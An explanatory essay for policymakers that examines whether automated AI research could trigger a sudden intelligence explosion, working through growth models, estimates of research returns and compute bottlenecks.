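# Judging whether a sudden shift to superintelligence deserves policymakers' attention, and why the idea is often dismissed in advance

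## The claim to be judged and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical surge in artificial intelligence (AI) progress in which AI systems take over so much of the work of building better AI that years of advances arrive within months. Some researchers think such a surge could carry AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it while governments were still drafting their response. Others doubt that it would start or keep going. Nobody has seen one, so ministers and advisers have to judge the idea from its mechanism, partial data and loosely similar past cases.

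The idea is at least as old as the field of AI. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and traces the mechanism to a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good. Good introduced the name "intelligence explosion" six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", a definition reprinted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026).

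Good argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord makes explicit that this step repeats, as each system builds a successor that is even better at building systems.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote his conclusion and answer that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input limits the process. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor manages a 5 percent improvement, the next 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but none is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first.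 Now suppose each machine is 10 percent better than the last. Fifty generations multiply ability about 117 times, which takes fifty years if a generation lasts a year and less than one year if it lasts a week. Good's argument doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Economists have adapted a growth model to AI research to supply both.

Good's machine is now called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. This differs from the US government's use of the word for all AI, under a September 2026 order described in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar, meaning AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual tasks. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is the takeoff, which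 people call fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

### Four claims that travel together

Someone who warns that superintelligence may arrive suddenly is usually making four claims at once:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It is near.
3. The passage to it from human-level AI would be fast.
4. The passage would break from earlier trends.

Whether superintelligence is possible depends on what machines can do in principle. How near it is depends on how capable AI is now and how quickly it is improving. How fast the shift would be depends on how strongly advances in AI speed up further AI research once AI does most of that research. Judging whether a development breaks from a trend requires first establishing what the trend is.

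These claims depend on each other less than the usual debate suggests. Only a disproof of possibility would settle the whole matter, because if superintelligence were impossible, it could be neither near nor quickly reached. Superintelligence could be sixty years away and still arrive within a month of the first human-level system, or human-level AI could arrive next year and superintelligence could take another forty years. An intelligence explosion also wouldn't guarantee superintelligence, since AI progress might speed up enormously and then stall short of it.

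### Sudden without a jump

The terms people most often confuse are speed and a break from trend. Suppose a capable human expert scores 100 on a test, and an AI system scores 0.1 but doubles its score every year. After seven years it scores 12.8, and a sensible observer might report that AI remains far below the expert. Three years later it scores 102.4. The growth followed the same trend for all ten years, but the end feels abrupt to anyone waiting for AI to reach the expert's level, because the system covered about seven-eighths of the distance in the last three years.

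A discontinuity, by contrast, is a jump far above the previous trend, with its size measured in years of progress at the old rate. The table shows the same test through the eighth year along three possible paths.

| Path | Year 7 | 7¼ | 7½ | 7¾ | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score keeps doubling every year | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 21.5 | 25.6 |
| Score doubles every three months from year 7 | 12.8 | 25.6 | 51.2 | 102.4 | 204.8 |
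| Score jumps eightfold just after year 7, then resumes the old pace | 12.8 | 121.8 | 144.8 | 172.2 | 204.8 |

Only the overnight jump, worth three years of progress at the old rate, is a discontinuity. Quarterly doubling produces the same three years of progress in nine months without a jump, though the faster pace does break from the trend. An intelligence explosion would look roughly like this from outside. An official who saw only the year-end scores would read 12.8 and then 204.8 in both cases and could not tell which had happened.

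*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses Mount Everest to illustrate that continuous change can still be steep. The mountain's face is continuous, but nobody would want to ski down it. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Although the model contains no jump, it would give a government only about one parliamentary term to respond.

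### How fast is fast

Researchers use the words "fast" and "slow" in ways that clash. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* sets out two of the older schemes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom went by the clock: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018 to go by the economy instead. On Christiano's test a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.)

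"Slow" is relative here. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, which is closer to the usual global rate, doubling takes about 23 years. So when a politician hears that an expert expects a slow takeoff, the expert may be predicting growth without modern precedent.

AI Impacts also looked for times when world output failed Christiano's test and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates for such periods rest on little evidence, and in 2020 AI Impacts marked its spreadsheet as temporarily wrong, so the finding supports little more than the claim that such breaks are very rare.

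Anyone can check Christiano's test against published statistics, but it measures AI indirectly, through the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually for years but adds little to output until it is nearly good enough to transform everything. The test would show a fast takeoff even though the technology had developed slowly. It could also miss rapid progress in AI. Experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time, so AI could improve rapidly while output barely grew, and a finance ministry watching growth figures would get no warning.

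*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress itself, which compresses years of progress into months or less. At ten times the present pace, for instance, a year's progress would take about five weeks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are among the paper's co-authors.

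Cunningham and colleagues use the term more strictly, for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. This could happen mathematically if each doubling of capability took half as long as the one before. If the first took twelve months, the next six, and the next three, infinitely many doublings would fit inside two years. Real systems would hit some limit first, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, but he thinks such a curve can still describe events well until the limit starts to slow growth. As a definition, though, it is too narrow. Ord shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, and a government would have little reason to care that such growth didn't meet the definition.

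Cunningham and colleagues' second term, self-sustaining acceleration, is more useful in practice. It means that AI systems alone can keep AI progress speeding up, with no growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition for a software-driven explosion.

From here on, "intelligence explosion" means what Chan and colleagues use it to mean, years of advance compressed into months or less, because public decisions succeed or fail on that timescale. They concede that the term is tricky to define precisely, and their definition doesn't specify a unit of "advance". Anyone who claims that an explosion has begun therefore needs to state a measure of advance and the earlier rate on that measure.

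### Where AI stands, and why governments should care about pace

In December 2026 AI is superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with proof-checking software the next day, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish, according to Chan and colleagues. They also cite Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that the share of the company's research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Cunningham and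 colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI speeding up AI development is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

Governments see only part of this. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Public tests are not a full substitute, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

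The pace of AI progress matters to governments because they act slowly. Chan and colleagues note that a country may need years to put new laws, institutions and physical defences in place, so a government that started only after a dangerous capability had appeared would finish too late. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to go from proposal to enforcement. If AI progresses steadily, the safeguard will apply to systems three years ahead of those its drafters knew. If progress is ten times faster in the third year, those systems will be twelve years ahead, measured at the old rate. Annual government budgets have the same problem on a smaller scale.

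Ord points out that faster progress, with bigger jumps between one model and the next, would also take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do. It would widen the gap between competitors too. At ten times the old pace, a company or country three months behind the leader would lag by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Some defences cannot speed up along with the threat. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture each vaccine dose and give it to a patient.

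So the right response depends on both how soon the transition to superintelligence comes and how fast it happens. If it is near but slow, governments can respond to events through ordinary lawmaking, provided they start soon. If it is fast but decades away, there is time to study it and build institutions. If it is both near and fast, a government will probably have only what it prepared beforehand.

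### Taking one claim for all four

Critics often refute one claim and treat the others as refuted too. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's further prediction that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear within the twentieth century. None did, which counts against Good's dating and gives some reason to distrust confident dates in general, but has no bearing on how long the shift would take once it began. A critic who shows that AI progress has followed smooth curves has answered only the prediction of a jump, since progress that doubled every quarter would also be smooth. Proving that no real quantity goes to infinity refutes a position that, if Ord is right, hardly anyone holds.

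Advocates make the same mistake in reverse. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that AI can surpass the best humans at a task long thought to be among the most intellectually demanding. It adds a good deal of support to the claim that superintelligence is possible, and some to the claim that it is near. But Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally, and a proof in number theory is little evidence of how quickly AI research would accelerate. Good's "unquestionably" is an early example of the mistake. Cunningham and colleagues quote his sentence to illustrate how some people treat full automation of AI research as enough to guarantee that progress would keep accelerating. The claim that AI will soon do all the work of an AI laboratory is a claim about nearness. An adviser who hears it still has to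 ask what each round of that work would yield and how long it would take.

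## Working out whether automated AI research could speed itself up

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke Good's argument into premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Machines will reach human-level intelligence.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be machines more intelligent than the cleverest human.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

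Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, lack of will or deliberate prevention. A government ban on the research would count as deliberate prevention, so it wouldn't refute the argument.

The first two premises have fairly general support. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster. They can also improve most of the methods that might produce a human-level machine, as they do with nearly every program, and so surpass the human level. Copying a human brain in software is an exception, because making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent.

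The argument depends most on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail in at least three ways. Intelligence may have a ceiling, returns may shrink with each generation (as in the earlier series of ever smaller improvements), or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Thorstad (2022) rejects growth assumptions of this kind as scientifically implausible in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. However, the thesis need not hold for ever or for every sort of machine. A hundred proportionate steps within one family of systems would be enough if they reached superintelligence.

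Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on "intelligence", which nobody knows how to measure across people and machines. It requires only an ability that helps its owner build systems with more of the same ability. Programming is one candidate, and AI research is now an obvious one. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with the first ability. Cunningham and colleagues build this restriction into their models by separating the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The narrow capabilities could accelerate while the broad ones lagged, for instance because data on other practical work was scarce. AI research could then advance rapidly with little benefit to medicine.

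### From better AI to a larger workforce

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds even better AI systems.

The argument is mainly about software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that go into AI, because software improvements can quickly speed up further research. A company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it exists, whereas an improved chip must first be manufactured. Older technologies have also helped improve themselves. For example, better chips run better chip-design tools. But people still did most of the designing, so the tools sped up only part of the work. As AI takes over more of the tasks, each advance speeds up more of the process that produces the next one.

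AI could add to the workforce through numbers, speed or ability. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined a version based on speed, in which machines would take over the work of doubling computer speeds, so that each doubling would halve the time needed for the next. Chalmers points out that this kind of speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, though each would help the other. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, adds that if everything in a society of machines sped up equally, it is unclear whether its members would notice an explosion. People outside that society, still living at human speed, would certainly notice one.

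Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated research workforce could get by dividing the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that language models could generate in a day by the number they use in a day's research work. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 (ten trillion) tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could generate enough tokens for about 20 million such runs a day.

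10^13 tokens a day ÷ 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

The second number is uncertain, so the paper varies it tenfold in each direction. That gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researcher equivalents, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier AI companies employ.

This figure measures capacity, and an official who quotes it should also state its conditions. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost about as much to run as present systems do, and that OpenAI would take all of that computing power away from its customers. The figure also counts workers, not the amount of research they would produce. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, write that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in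 five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come in sequence. If research output rose only with the square root of the headcount, a workforce 10,000 times larger would produce 100 times as much research.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) base their argument on how fast AI's cognitive labour is growing rather than on its current size. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humans'. This hardly affects the combined total while the AI share is small. Once that share rivals the human one, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. But their growth figure includes a rapid increase in computing power, so it doesn't show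 that software improvements could keep the process going on a fixed stock of chips, which is the harder test and the one that matters for a sudden shift.

### A model of the loop

To run that test, researchers borrow a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model ideas get harder to find, and technology keeps advancing because the number of researchers keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors fit this pattern, since steady progress in them has taken ever more research effort. Chan and colleagues write the model for AI as:

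dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, or how much AI capability a fixed amount of computing power yields, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much additional labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast; below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve.

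Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting that into the equation and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. With every doubling, progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and stays at the same pace if they are equal. Researchers usually state this condition through the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which must be above 1 for the loop to accelerate.

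Papers define r differently, so comparing their values requires checking which definition each one uses. Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A once the workforce grows with A. This exponent and the ratio λ/β pass 1 at the same point, but they generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for instance, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3.

In effect, r replaces the proportionality thesis with a number that researchers can try to estimate.

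### Two worked examples

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so every doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, based on an estimate of how fast software improvements currently double training efficiency. Reaching a tenfold faster pace requires about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. The nine doublings take about 17 months in total.

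If instead λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, values chosen only for illustration, then r = 0.8. Each doubling takes 2^0.2, or about 1.15, times as long as the last, and nine doublings take about 75 months.

| Doubling of software efficiency | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01: months it takes | Months so far | λ = 0.8, β = 1.0: months it takes | Months so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
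| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

Both cases end after nine doublings, with software 512 times as efficient as at the start. By then, progress is more than ten times faster than at the start in the first case and less than a third of its starting pace in the second. At r = 1, the nine doublings would take 40.5 months. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on because the first doubling takes the same time in both.

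The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed depends on the gap between λ and β. Halving both exponents in the first example, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r unchanged, but each doubling then takes 87 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 32 months instead of 17. The halved values may well be more sensible. The example uses estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who themselves call a λ of 1.40 unrealistic because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. They hope that the ratio is still about right even though the data can't pin down the separate exponents. Even if it is, the 17-month figure depends on the individual exponents.

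Both examples also start from today's pace, although automation might have raised it a good deal by then. At λ = 0.8, an eighteenfold increase in research effort would make progress ten times faster, if nothing else were in short supply. Even with r at 0.8, which makes each doubling slower than the last, the first doubling would then take two weeks and all nine about seven and a half months. The same progress would take more than three years at today's pace. Ho and Whitfill make the general point that r mainly governs the long run. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but on this arithmetic a large enough initial boost could produce years of progress in months even with r below 1.

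### Estimates of r

Nobody has measured r directly. Ho and Whitfill estimated it for three fields of AI by comparing growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with earlier estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold for explosive growth.

These estimates are very uncertain. A 90 percent credible interval contains the true value with 90 percent probability, provided the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. The intervals run from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is close to 1.

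Even that result depends on how one counts research effort. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in modern language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on computing power. On those figures, software efficiency grew slightly more slowly than the inputs, and r is about 0.96, roughly half their central estimate from papers. But this measure leaves out research by others that OpenAI draws on. Cunningham and colleagues, using similar data, put the ratio at about 1.

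*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, by Erdil and colleagues, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. This is lower than the estimates for the other fields, and it deserves some attention because chess has the best data on results. Chess programs have ratings that show their strength over time, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for the other fields. But chess is only one field, and it is much narrower than AI research.

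Several known problems push the estimates in a particular direction:

- **Too high.** The data come from years in which computing power grew very fast, so r may give software some of the credit that belongs to hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs.
- **Too low.** Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better use of tools. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, although a crowd of mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one.
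- **Either way.** Counting the authors or papers in a field can miss contributors or include irrelevant ones. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would raise r, because academic research effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside the companies.

These biases don't obviously cancel out. The largest known adjustment is for computing power. If experiments need as much of it as past spending suggests, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r fall to about a third of their original values, which puts them below 1. The evidence is consistent with an r somewhat above or somewhat below 1, and I doubt anyone knows which is right.

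All this concerns AI research after full automation. To judge the loop as it works today, Cunningham and colleagues look at how much research productivity rises as models improve. They measure improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If returns to research are 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, a gain of about 15 percent per point. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point, which would raise productivity by only about 50 percent. They consider the numbers very uncertain.

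### More researchers or better ones

The model is meant to describe an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't require AI systems to become more intelligent. Ord says that the standard version describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", because the growth comes from running more AI researchers on the same chips. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But running more copies may achieve little by itself. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

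The problem comes from the step E = kA. This step holds if A measures how cheaply a model runs, because halving the cost doubles the number of copies. But if A measures how cheaply a company can train a model, a higher A means more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that this extra capability is worth a proportionate number of additional researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r for AI research mostly use training efficiency, while the size of the workforce depends most directly on running costs.

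Tadepalli tries to deal with this by splitting AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power delivers on those tasks. An AI that gets better at a task it can already do therefore counts as more efficient rather than more capable. In the model, both must improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

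If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no computing power for the tasks it can do, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. In Tadepalli's central case, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises total research capacity only about sixfold. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more tasks, but the same computing power must be divided among them. The number of AI researchers doesn't grow, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

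Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each half, and both must be above 1. Efficiency grew at an estimated continuous rate of 0.92 a year and research labour at 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability return is harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Given the mix of task lengths in METR's test set, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still have to do. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. So the more likely constraint is how quickly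 AI gets cheaper to run at a given standard. The capability figure depends heavily on the assumption that the tasks in the test set resemble the work of an AI laboratory.

The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use. In the model, people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. An AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue would count only as a gain in efficiency.

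### When an estimate turns into a forecast

The claim that "progress would speed up tenfold within about 17 months" is conditional, though it could easily reach a minister as a prediction. It describes what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research, if r stayed at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared. It includes no date for full automation and no probability that the conditions will hold. Chan and colleagues also say that r must eventually fall below 1, because progress will run into computational and physical limits.

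The central estimate also doesn't show how much the answer varies within the range of error. As another illustration, if β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the top of the interval for computer vision gives a tenfold speed-up in about eight months. At the bottom, the tenfold speed-up never arrives, because each doubling takes longer than the one before. An adviser who reports only the middle of the interval leaves out the possibility that matters most for the decision.

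Conditions that each look likely can also be less likely to hold together. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges meant to span the published evidence. The efficiency return was above 1 in 56 percent of the runs and the capability return in 85 percent, but both were above 1 in only 49 percent. Tadepalli warns that this last figure "is not the probability" of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen and on a model that omits some of the main obstacles.

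The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Economists developed the model for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years, far outside the range of data the model has been fitted to. Ord shows that the model's smooth equations also ignore the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

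Low estimates call for the same caution as high ones. The range for chess includes values above 1, and the 9 percent gain, though below the threshold of 15 percent, has been rising. Neither estimate proves that an explosion cannot happen.

Better data, especially on the rate of efficiency progress, could narrow the range. In Tadepalli's runs, learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for learning all the other inputs together. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

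## Checking what could slow or stop the speed-up

The growth model behind these estimates leaves out most of what could slow or stop an intelligence explosion. Research needs experiments as well as researchers, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a model takes months. The more useful question is how much progress each obstacle would allow before it took effect, though critics often present such obstacles as reasons why an explosion can't happen. A limit that takes effect after a twofold speed-up would make an explosion nearly harmless, while one that takes effect only after a thousandfold improvement in AI would make little difference to a government.

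### Ideas that get harder to find

The growth model assumes that research gets harder as a field matures. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the standard source on this, and Chan and colleagues cite it for fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. AI research has also used up some easy gains, each of which a laboratory can discover only once. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing a model's size with the amount of data it learns from.

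This gives some support to Thorstad, who rejects the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis. If every improvement is harder than the last, a research team of fixed size slows down, but an automated team would grow. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, the AI workforce would grow that much within months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements. They cite the price of running a language model at a given level of performance, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall.

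The historical record shows that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show that this happens too quickly for a growing AI workforce to keep up. Figures from the older literature should also be used carefully, because Bloom and colleagues measure research effort in dollars, which buy equipment as well as people, whereas a software-driven explosion has to rely on additional labour alone. Chan and colleagues note that this makes the relevant r lower.

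Estimates based on a single company can understate the speed-up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which the industry can become self-amplifying even when no single company is, because companies share improvements.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the research workforce grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power as before. How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experimenting. A researcher with more time can choose experiments more carefully or learn the same things from smaller ones.

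The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other in research. When the price of labour relative to computing power rises by 1 percent, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of computing power to labour by σ percent. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input eventually limits research output. If σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road.

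Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for the feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips:

- **σ above 1.** Chips don't stop the loop, and the condition is still that r is above 1.
- **σ equal to 1.** AI labour counts only in proportion to its weight in research. If that weight is one-third, r has to be above 3.
- **σ below 1.** Unlimited acceleration requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But then human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

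They then estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In their baseline model, they interpret this as companies substituting computing power for labor, and they estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, if the price of computing power relative to wages halves, a company will use about six times as much of it per employee.

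Their second model is based on the number of experiments instead of raw computing power. An idea for a very large AI model may need to be tested at close to full size, and the largest models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. If the price of computing power halves while the leading models come to need ten times as much of it, a full-size test costs five times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet the companies didn't shift their spending towards researchers. The second model's estimate of σ is −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

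The two models use the same companies and prices. They produce opposite results because only one is built on the assumption that a useful experiment needs more computing power as the leading AI models get larger.

Neither number deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they set it at one-third of training computing power for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took about 10 percent of research and development computing power and experiments took the rest.

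The baseline result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu price computing power differently, σ drops to 0.893, which changes the finding from substitutes to complements. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but that seems to understate the difference in this case.

Asking only whether σ is above or below 1 is also too narrow. Whitfill and Wu define an explosion as growth without limit, but a large, limited jump would be enough to trouble a government. The table shows how large such a jump could be, using their formula for combining labour and computing power. It assumes that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research costs, close to a split that Cunningham and colleagues cite for model training, and that the research workforce grows 10,000-fold with no new chips.

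| σ | Research effort with 10,000 times the workforce | Limit with an unlimited workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 4.2 times | 5.1 times |
| 0.893 | 8.2 times | About 30 times |
| 1 | 22 times | None |
| 2.58 | About 1,700 times | None |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is 0.5, the shortage of chips prevents almost any speed-up. At 0.893, labour and computing power are still complements and the shortage still limits research effort, but effort rises eightfold well before it reaches that limit. The argument that computing power will be the bottleneck therefore depends on σ being well below 1, and nobody has reliable evidence on whether it is.

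Chan and colleagues reply that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments to large models, and that AI could get better at this. But it would have to keep getting better, because Whitfill and Wu show that a one-off gain in extrapolation doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. More efficient software doesn't change them either, because it reduces the compute needed to train the experimental and leading models by the same proportion.

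A shortage of chips could also limit the gains from better software. Tadepalli cites an analysis by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of that gain came from changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. These changes might yield much less if companies could no longer enlarge their runs. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies found methods suited to huge training runs because they were planning huge runs, and that a fixed stock of chips would give them a reason to look for other methods.

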